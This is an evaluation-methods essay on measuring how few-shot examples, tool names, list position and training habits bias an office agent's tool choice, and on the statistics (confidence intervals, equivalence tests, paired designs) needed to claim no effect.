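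For the office agent, the documentation would state that `web_search` searches the company's files and that `file_search` searches the public web. The harness must make the tools behave accordingly. If the prompt also contains the example with `calendar_lookup`, the agent's first call for the handbook question can point to three different influences:

- `web_search`: the agent followed the documentation.
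- `file_search`: it followed the usual meaning of the name.
- `calendar_lookup`: it copied the example.

Most conflict items distinguish copying from only one alternative, so a habit from training can be mistaken for planning. This item distinguishes copying, habit and planning from one another. A swapped version needs another wrong tool that could also find the date of the trade fair, such as a search of the staff chat.

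A call to `file_search` on this item is hard to interpret because a careful agent might reasonably suspect that somebody had mixed up the descriptions. Turk encountered a similar problem. When a program changed one part of a patient's record, other parts sometimes still implied the original fact, and a model could mistake the change for a data-entry error. Medical reviewers judged 37 of 100 sampled cases incoherent. In another group of 153 planned changes, 73 altered nothing. The swapped descriptions must therefore agree with the standing instructions, error messages and tool results. Even then, success on this item is much stronger evidence than failure.

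Before using any of these items, it helps to measure the agent's habits by removing the tool list and seeing which tool name it produces most often, as Qi and colleagues did. In their tests, when the correct tool was the one the model usually named, error rates stayed low however strong the habit was. A test with familiar tools could therefore miss such habits.

### A request that no tool can meet

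An agent that plans should also recognize when none of its tools can do the task. Suppose the employee asks the office agent to move Tuesday's staff meeting to three o'clock. The tool `calendar_lookup` can read the calendar but can't change it, so the agent should say it can't move the meeting.

Models find it harder to decline a request when a plausible but wrong tool is available than when no tool seems to fit. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined the errors of three models on 240 requests for which they should not have called any tool. Each model made between 6 and 17 wrong calls, always to a tool whose name or arguments overlapped with the request. Asked about traffic laws in Texas, for example, one model called `lawsuit_search`. Training on easier cases may not help. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*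 (2026), a small model trained to decline when the necessary tool was missing became less likely to decline when a plausible but wrong tool was present. On one set of irrelevant requests, the share it declined fell from 74.4% to 66.4%.

Leading models also make such mistakes. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that top models correctly refrained from calling irrelevant tools 80.2% of the time on average. Before attributing unnecessary calls to the examples, testers should therefore run the office test without examples to measure how often the model makes such calls anyway.

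*When2Call* (2025) provides suitable categories for the agent's response: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question, or a statement that it can't do the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) adds that using other tools as a workaround does not count as declining. By that rule, an agent that emailed a colleague to move the meeting would fail, even though many employees would welcome the email. The simplest solution is to leave `send_email` off the tool list for this item.

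An agent that declined every request would pass this part of the test, so each item needs a second stage. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing tool after the agent's first response and checks whether the agent then calls it. Qwen3-8B made an appropriate first decision 32.0% of the time, but scored 13.0% when success also required the correct later call. For the office agent, the new tool would be `calendar_edit`.

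The same six conditions apply, except that the relevant example now shows an agent declining a different request, since there is no right tool to call. In most of the other conditions, the prompt contains a call, which might encourage the agent to call a tool whatever the request. If unnecessary calls increase in the placeholder condition, that would suggest the call format is the cause, because the placeholder contains no real tool.

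### Why the test needs both controls

In a longer task, the agent must find the refund rules and email them to a customer. The table shows which simple explanations could still account for the agent's behavior if it makes the correct calls.

| Example | Familiar tools | Held-out tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a museum's opening hours and emails them | Copying or habit | Copying the sequence |
| Edits a logo | Habit | Neither copying nor habit is likely |

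With the logo example and familiar tools, the agent can't copy the right sequence from the prompt, but it could repeat a habit from training, where it has probably seen many searches followed by emails. With the museum example and renamed tools, it can't rely on familiar names, but it can copy the plan of looking something up and emailing it, and get the new names from the documentation. Only an unrelated example combined with held-out tools makes both copying and habit unlikely explanations. The held-out tools must also behave in a new way, because the agent could still follow its habit of searching and then emailing if the tools were only renamed.

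The agent could still choose the correct tool by matching words in the request to words in the tool's description. To make this less likely, the employee could ask what the company owes people who send things back, while the tool's description refers to passages from documents on the staff drive. Adding a plausible but wrong tool can make the item harder still. Qi and colleagues added tools with similar names but different functions, such as `email_draft_manager` beside `send_email`. The office agent could have a `refund_tracker` that shows only whether a payment has gone out.

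Each request also needs a partner that requires a different tool, to catch an agent that always calls `file_search`. The handbook request could be paired with a request for a competitor's refund rules, which the agent should look up on the web. Qi and colleagues built such pairs with a shared tool list. In one pair, the first request was for the capital of Brazil and the second was for its largest city. When existing methods for reducing tool errors corrected a mistake on one request, they introduced a new mistake on its partner 37% to 50% of the time.

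All six conditions should run with both familiar and held-out tools. Copying might be stronger with invented names, because the agent has less other information to rely on, or weaker, because it has to read the documentation more closely. Nobody has measured this, so a value of *K* from one set of tools should not be assumed to hold for the other.

### Scoring the first call, the set and the order

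A single success rate would mix several kinds of copying. The simplest score records only whether the agent first calls the correct tool, the example's tool, another wrong tool, a nonexistent tool, or no tool. It is the best measure of tool choice because the agent has read only the prompt by then. Separating the wrong calls also avoids a weakness of P(copy), which compares only two of the possible answers.

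Formatting mistakes need their own category. Chen and colleagues describe a scorer that required the key `name` and rejected calls that used `function_name`, even when the function and its arguments were right. They rescored the same outputs, accepting either key. They still counted a wrong tool or a missing argument as an error, and a test of tool choice should do the same.

The second score concerns the set of tools used in the whole run. If *S* is the set that the agent called and *S*\* the set that the task needs, then

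precision = |*S* ∩ *S*\*| / |*S*| and recall = |*S* ∩ *S*\*| / |*S*\*|.

An agent that finds the refund rules and then sends an unrequested email has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) shows why both numbers matter. The agents had three groups of equivalent scheduling tools with neutral descriptions, and the group that worked changed without warning. After one switch to a group that had not worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, but only 25% of its calls to the three groups went to the one that worked. A test that checked only whether the agent had used the right tool would have missed its continued calls to the other two groups.

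Order is harder to score because tasks often allow more than one. In an office benchmark described in *Learning API Functionality from In-Context Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (2025), an agent must call `search_emails` before `reply_email` to get the message's identification number. But if an employee asks for the refund rules and the date of the next staff meeting, the agent can look up either first. *ToolLIFT* (2026) handles this by scoring the choice of tools separately from the links between calls, where a link means that one call uses another's output. *AuditKIT* (2026) notes that a run can depart from the reference order and still succeed.

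Copied sequences are best tested on tasks that allow tools to be called in either order. One version of the prompt could contain an example that calls `file_search` and then `calendar_lookup`, and another could reverse the two calls. A change in the agent's own order can reveal the example's influence, while success rate can't, because both orders are correct. The comparison also needs runs without examples, because agents have habitual sequences. In the ScienceWorld game, for instance, `look_around` usually followed `go_to`.

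### Why earlier calls contaminate later ones

After the agent's first call, its context contains more than the example. If it wrongly called `web_search`, the context also includes that call and perhaps another company's refund policy. The example, the first call or something in the result could then lead to a second web search, so the conditions no longer differ only in their examples.

Earlier mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and reports that performance improved when models saw fewer of their previous turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes that research, adds that the effect disappeared when the models could reason at length. Agents that can reason at length may therefore differ from those that can't in their later calls, even if an example affects their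 first call equally.

One way to limit the contamination is to correct the history after each step. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose which tools an agent sees, did this in its main tests by recording the agent's choice, then replacing it with the correct call before the next step. In other tests, the agent continued from its own calls. With the correction, the office agent would reach the second step with the same successful `file_search` in its history in every condition.

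The correction itself gives the agent a fresh example of good tool use, which could weaken the influence of the original example. The later scores would then understate how much the agent copies in practice. Letting the agent continue from its own mistakes measures the total harm more realistically, but doesn't show where the harm came from. A developer who cares about both should report the two kinds of run separately.

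A compromise is to reuse a history that the agent really produced. Ye started several runs from the same recorded opening and then changed the conditions, leaving one run unchanged as a control. A researcher could likewise let the office agent make its first call with no examples, save the history, and rebuild the prompt for each of the six conditions before the second call. The histories would be identical, and no example could have influenced the first call.

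## Why a finding of no bias is hard to establish

A test that finds no effect from examples may have been too small to detect one. Even a large test covers only some tasks, prompts and model versions. An agent that ignores its examples can still favor certain tools, because models have strong tool preferences even without examples. Testers need to measure those preferences first to separate them from any effect of the examples.

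### Preferences without examples

The most detailed measurements come from *BiasBusters*, which appeared in October 2025. A team from Oxford and Microsoft sorted 50 tools from the online marketplace RapidAPI into ten groups of five that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests for each group, and the researchers removed any that favored one tool. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

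Because any of the five tools would do, they treated an even split as unbiased and measured the distance from it:

δ = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/5|,

where *P*ᵢ is the share of runs in which the model picked tool *i*. This is the share of choices that would have to move to other tools to make the split even. They calculated δ for the tools and again for the positions on the list, then averaged the two.

| Model | δ for tools | δ for positions | Average |
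|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

These averages indicate more bias than their size suggests. A model that always picked the same tool would score 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions, and one that always picked the first tool on the list would score the reverse, so both would average only 0.4. The models tended to rely on position when no tool in the group stood out.

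Scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their parameters shifted 45% of Gemini's choices, while changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. But the preferences did not come only from wording, since Gemini's choices became less even when the descriptions were scrambled. The similarity between request and description was the best predictor, but combined with the other features the researchers measured, it explained less than 40% of the variation between tools. Training can also create a preference. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on text about one language-identification tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

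To reduce the bias, the researchers had a small model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that could handle the request, and then picked one at random. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average δ fell from 0.380 to 0.094. The same method might reduce bias from examples if the small model never saw them, but the researchers did not test this. It would do little for the handbook question, which has only one right tool.

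Other audits also show that trivial differences can affect which of several equivalent tools a model chooses. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (originally titled *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*), gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools. It correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The favored position varies between models. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that two small OpenAI models strongly favored the first of two identical listings. In an exploratory test with two neutral listings, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first only 21% of the time. Empty praise such as "world-class" also raised a tool's share of choices, by about 43 percentage points in the two OpenAI models when four kinds of praise were combined.

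In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found that argument names had large effects on tool choice. They gave five recent models two email tools that differed in one argument name. When they renamed `to` as `recipient_id` in one tool, the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When they renamed it `receiver`, the models chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Perhaps `recipient_id` suggests that the tool needs an identification number rather than an email address.

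Such preferences matter less when only one tool fits. When a request asked to copy someone in on an email, all five models chose the tool with a `cc` field every time, even when it was listed second. In *TTPA*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the candidate tools on a benchmark that scores whether a model completes the task. Success rates changed by at most 6.5 points, with some rising and others falling. Examples, too, can probably influence an agent most when several tools look plausible.

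Qi and colleagues also found strong habits when they removed the tool list. On average, the six models gave their most frequent tool name in 61% to 78% of samples.

### Measuring from the baseline

Comparing an agent's choices with an even split doesn't measure the effect of examples, although an even split is a sensible standard for interchangeable tools. Suppose an agent with two equivalent search tools picks the first in 90% of runs, with or without examples. Its choices are far from even, but the examples have no effect. Now suppose another agent picks the first tool in 80% of runs without examples and 50% with them. Its choices are evenly split only because the examples lowered that rate by 30 percentage points.

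The right baseline for the office agent is its own choices on the same tasks, either without the examples or with examples that lack the feature under test. An even split across tools would make no sense as a baseline, because the agent would then consult the calendar for a quarter of all handbook questions.

### An invented result

Suppose a developer gives the office agent 400 separate tasks in each of three conditions and counts how often it wrongly calls `web_search`. The numbers are invented.

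| Prompt | Wrong calls | Share of 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 48 | 12% |
| Conflicting example | 124 | 31% |
| Unrelated example | 56 | 14% |

If the tasks in each condition are independent, the standard error of the difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

SE = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*],

where *n* is the number of tasks per condition. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

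The conflicting example clearly raised the share of wrong calls, by 19 percentage points compared with no examples (interval about 13.5 to 24.5). The increase was 17 points (interval about 11 to 23) compared with the unrelated example, which controls for the presence of an example.

The share was 2 points higher with the unrelated example, with an interval of about −2.7 to 6.7 points. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can't conclude that the unrelated example had an effect. But the developer can't rule one out either, because the data are also compatible with an increase of 6 points, which would mean 50% more wrong calls.

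It helps to report the smallest effect the test could reliably have found. By convention, this is the true effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here it is 6.7 points, but it would be 17 points with only 60 tasks per condition, as for some models in the AlfWorld experiments.

The same experiment can give strong evidence of no effect on one measure and weak evidence on another. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) placed 100 medical exchanges in Qwen3.5-9B's prompt, written as if the model had given the answers. Replacing correct answers with harmful ones caused little or no detectable change in how the model answered other questions. The test could reliably detect changes as small as 2.5 points on questions about seeking power or resources for itself, but only changes of 11.1 points or more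 in whether the model refused harmful requests, so the refusal result is much weaker evidence of no effect.

### Testing for equivalence

The developer needs an equivalence test to support a claim of no meaningful effect. The developer sets a tolerance *m*, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The test succeeds only if the data rule out effects of that size or larger in both directions. The standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% because the procedure tests each side at the 5% level.

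With a tolerance of 5 points, the invented result fails. Its 90% interval runs from −1.9 to 5.9, so the data don't rule out an effect just above 5 points. If the observed difference *d* stayed at 2 points, the number of tasks needed in each condition would be

*n* = [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] × [1.645 / (*m* − *d*)]² = 0.226 × (1.645 / 0.03)² ≈ 680.

A careful developer would plan for more than 680 tasks. If the true effect is 2 points, a new test of that size will show an effect above 2 about half the time, and it would then fail. An 80% chance of passing requires about 1,550 tasks, which comes from replacing 1.645 in the formula with 1.645 + 0.842. If the true effect is 5 points or more, the test should fail, and extra tasks won't help it pass.

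The developer must choose the tolerance before seeing the results, because the same data would have passed with a tolerance of 6 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none stated a numerical tolerance in advance.

There is no standard tolerance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a 5-point tolerance by noting that the gaps of interest were 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale and also reports results for 5 and 7. For the office agent, the tolerance should depend on how much harm a wrong tool call does. A few needless web searches may not matter, but a 5-point increase in unrequested emails would be unacceptable.

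A study can also report the smallest tolerance that its data support and let readers decide whether it is small enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports 5.9 points for the unrelated example.

An effect can pass an equivalence test without being zero, as long as it is small enough relative to the test's tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. Four models had detectably different scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 10 points.

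### Pairing tasks and repeating runs

The calculation so far treats the tasks in each condition as unrelated. If the developer uses the same 400 tasks in both, each task can serve as its own control. The standard error then depends on how many tasks change:

SE = √[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*],

where *b* is the share of tasks on which the agent makes the wrong call only with the example, and *c* is the share on which it does so only without it.

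If *b* is 5% and *c* is 3%, the difference is still 2 points, but the 90% interval narrows to about −0.3 to 4.3, which passes the test with a tolerance of 5. If *b* is 12% and *c* is 10%, the interval is about as wide as it was without pairing. Pairing helps only if the agent tends to make mistakes on the same tasks in both conditions. In 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, Singh found that a paired test typically needed about a quarter as many items as an unpaired one.

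Pairing requires linking each task's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) bases a claim of equivalence on averages from just three runs. The researchers acknowledge that a task-by-task comparison would have been stronger, but they had not linked the results this way.

Repeated runs are useful because the same prompt can produce different calls, but they can't replace more tasks. Suppose the developer ran 100 tasks four times each instead of 400 tasks once. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, the 400 runs would contain only as much information as 160 separate tasks. Without pairing, the 90% interval for the 2-point difference would widen to about −4.2 to 8.2. Treating the runs as independent would make the interval too narrow.

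Two simple methods avoid the mistake. *M-GATE* (2026) averages three runs of each item before testing for equivalence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, calculates intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping all of each task's runs together. If the budget allows only 400 runs, 400 tasks run once each will usually give a more precise average than 100 tasks run four times. Repeated runs are better for finding which tasks the example affects.

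### Effects that cancel, and distances made of noise

An average can hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose the unrelated example raised wrong calls from 12% to 24% on half of the tasks and lowered them from 12% to 4% on the other half. The overall share would be 14%, as in the invented result. An equivalence test that used only the average wouldn't detect these opposite effects, even with a million tasks.

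Singh found a similar pattern in two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, whose scores on grade-school maths problems differed by 0.58 points. One version alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone solved 8.5%. In 145 of the wider set of comparisons, the compressed model and the original had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right.

Counting the tasks whose results changed avoids cancellation, but some results change by chance. If the office agent has a 12% chance of a wrong call on every task, two runs with the same prompt will give different results on about 21% of tasks. The developer therefore has to compare the number of changes between conditions with the number between repeated runs of one condition.

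Distance measures such as δ also average above zero when there is no bias, because they ignore the direction of each difference, so chance differences don't cancel out. A model that chose among five tools with equal probability would have an average δ of about 0.04 in 500 independent runs and about 0.18 in 20. The scores in *BiasBusters* are far too high for noise to explain, but a similar score from 20 runs would be much weaker evidence of bias.

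The same applies to the distance between two conditions. Suppose the office agent's true shares for its four tools are 84%, 12%, 2% and 2%. Two batches of 400 runs with the same prompt would differ by about 2.7 points on average, and two batches of 100 by about 5.5. Splitting the runs without examples in half shows how large the distance is when the prompt hasn't changed, provided each half is as large as the batches in the real comparison.

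Kaplan used this kind of check on 40 configurations of two models, with each configuration answering the same questions twice. On questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. A developer who tests 40 kinds of example should likewise expect about two apparent effects even if none is real.

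Looking for opposite effects means testing groups of tasks separately, which leaves fewer tasks in each test. Wang tested single kinds of praise on subjects held back from the main analysis and found no significant effects. But that part of the study could reliably detect only effects of 16 to 26 points, so Wang rightly gives these results little weight.

### Several right tools, and graders that reject them

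Many tasks have more than one acceptable tool. The office agent can find the date of a trade fair with either `web_search` or `calendar_lookup`. An example might make it switch from always using one to always using the other, but measuring only accuracy would not reveal this because accuracy would stay at 100%.

If the grader accepts only `calendar_lookup`, the same switch looks like a large drop in accuracy. It is safest to record which tool the agent called and decide separately which tools were acceptable. The record should also allow for more than one call. Based on figures from Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 correctly used both identical tools in about 13% of cases, so a score that assumed a single choice would have misrepresented those cases.

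Graders can also reject a valid tool call because of its format. When Singh changed only the program that extracted the final answer from a model's output, measured accuracy on maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Kaplan argues that a grader's errors largely cancel when it makes the same errors before and after a change. That argument is weaker for few-shot examples, because they often change the format of a call. An unrelated example might make the agent's calls easier to parse but also lead it to choose the wrong tool more often. If the grader counts malformed calls as failures, the two effects could offset each other, leaving the success rate unchanged.

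### Scores near 0% or 100%

If the agent never calls the wrong tool in 400 runs with or without the example, the standard formula gives a difference of zero and a zero-width interval, even though a true error rate of up to about 0.7% in either condition would be compatible with the data. Wang marks such results as ceilings and warns that their intervals don't express uncertainty.

The tasks may also have been too easy to show any influence. An example that triples the odds of a wrong call raises a 50% error rate to 75%, but raises a 1% rate only to about 3%. The influence is equally strong in both cases, but a test with easy tasks could well miss the smaller increase.

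When scores are extreme, one preference can also hide others. In some of Li and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen3.7-Plus always chose according to list position. Their statistical model could not estimate the effects of the tools' names or descriptions in those cases, so a coefficient near zero was not evidence that these had no influence. For the office agent, the developer could add requests that are harder to match to a tool, so that the error rate without examples is well above zero. With an open model, the developer could also measure the logits of the tool names, which can shift even when the final choice does not.

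### One model version, one prompt template

A confidence interval from 400 tasks describes uncertainty about similar tasks. Running more tasks doesn't extend it to a new model version or a new prompt template. If all 400 tasks use the same standing instructions, the developer has tested only one template.

Changes in wording can greatly affect a model's choices. *BiasBusters* tested GPT-3.5 with three versions of the system prompt. Rewording it sometimes changed the model's choices only slightly and sometimes radically, but never removed the bias. The surrounding software could also affect the results, so *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), an audit of whether coding models prefer their own developers' services, repeats its experiments with a second harness.

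Developers may not know that the model has changed. *BiasBusters* found unusually large variation in some of its DeepSeek results. The researchers had used a general model name that always pointed to the latest version, and the company had updated the model between runs, so they had to collect all the DeepSeek results again. Recording an exact version name helps when the provider offers one, and repeating the no-example runs at the end can reveal a change during the test.

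An agent that shows no bias with reasoning on may still show it with reasoning off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two gave nearly the same share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest. With reasoning off, the share was 30 percentage points lower for the model trained on the mostly harmful advice. This influence came from training, so the gap may be a different size when the influence comes from examples in the prompt. But a developer who tests an agent only with reasoning on could miss a bias that appears after someone turns it off to save money.

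### What each claim requires

The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each also requires the evidence for the claims above it. The invented result for the unrelated example supports only the first claim.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "We detected no effect here" | A comparison with the same agent's baseline, an interval for the difference, and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect |
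| "Any average effect here is smaller than 5 points" | A tolerance set in advance, a 90% interval entirely within it, and a calculation that accounts for paired tasks and repeated runs |
| "No kind of task here shows a larger effect" | A successful equivalence test for each tool and each kind of task, with acceptable alternatives counted as correct and error rates away from 0% and 100% |
| "Irrelevant examples have little effect on this agent's tool choice" | The same result with several sets of examples, prompt templates and reasoning settings, with familiar and held-out tools, and for later calls as well as the first; a new test after each model update |
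| "This agent chooses its tools by independent planning" | Evidence that its choices also change correctly when the task, the documentation or earlier results change in a relevant way |
| "This agent is unbiased" | Evidence about every irrelevant influence, including list position, wording and habits from training, in every situation the agent might meet |

No finite test can show that an agent has no bias in choosing tools. An agent could pass every test for the influence of its few-shot examples and still choose whichever suitable tool is listed first. A developer can make a narrower claim by specifying the influence tested, the tools, the model version and the largest effect treated as negligible.
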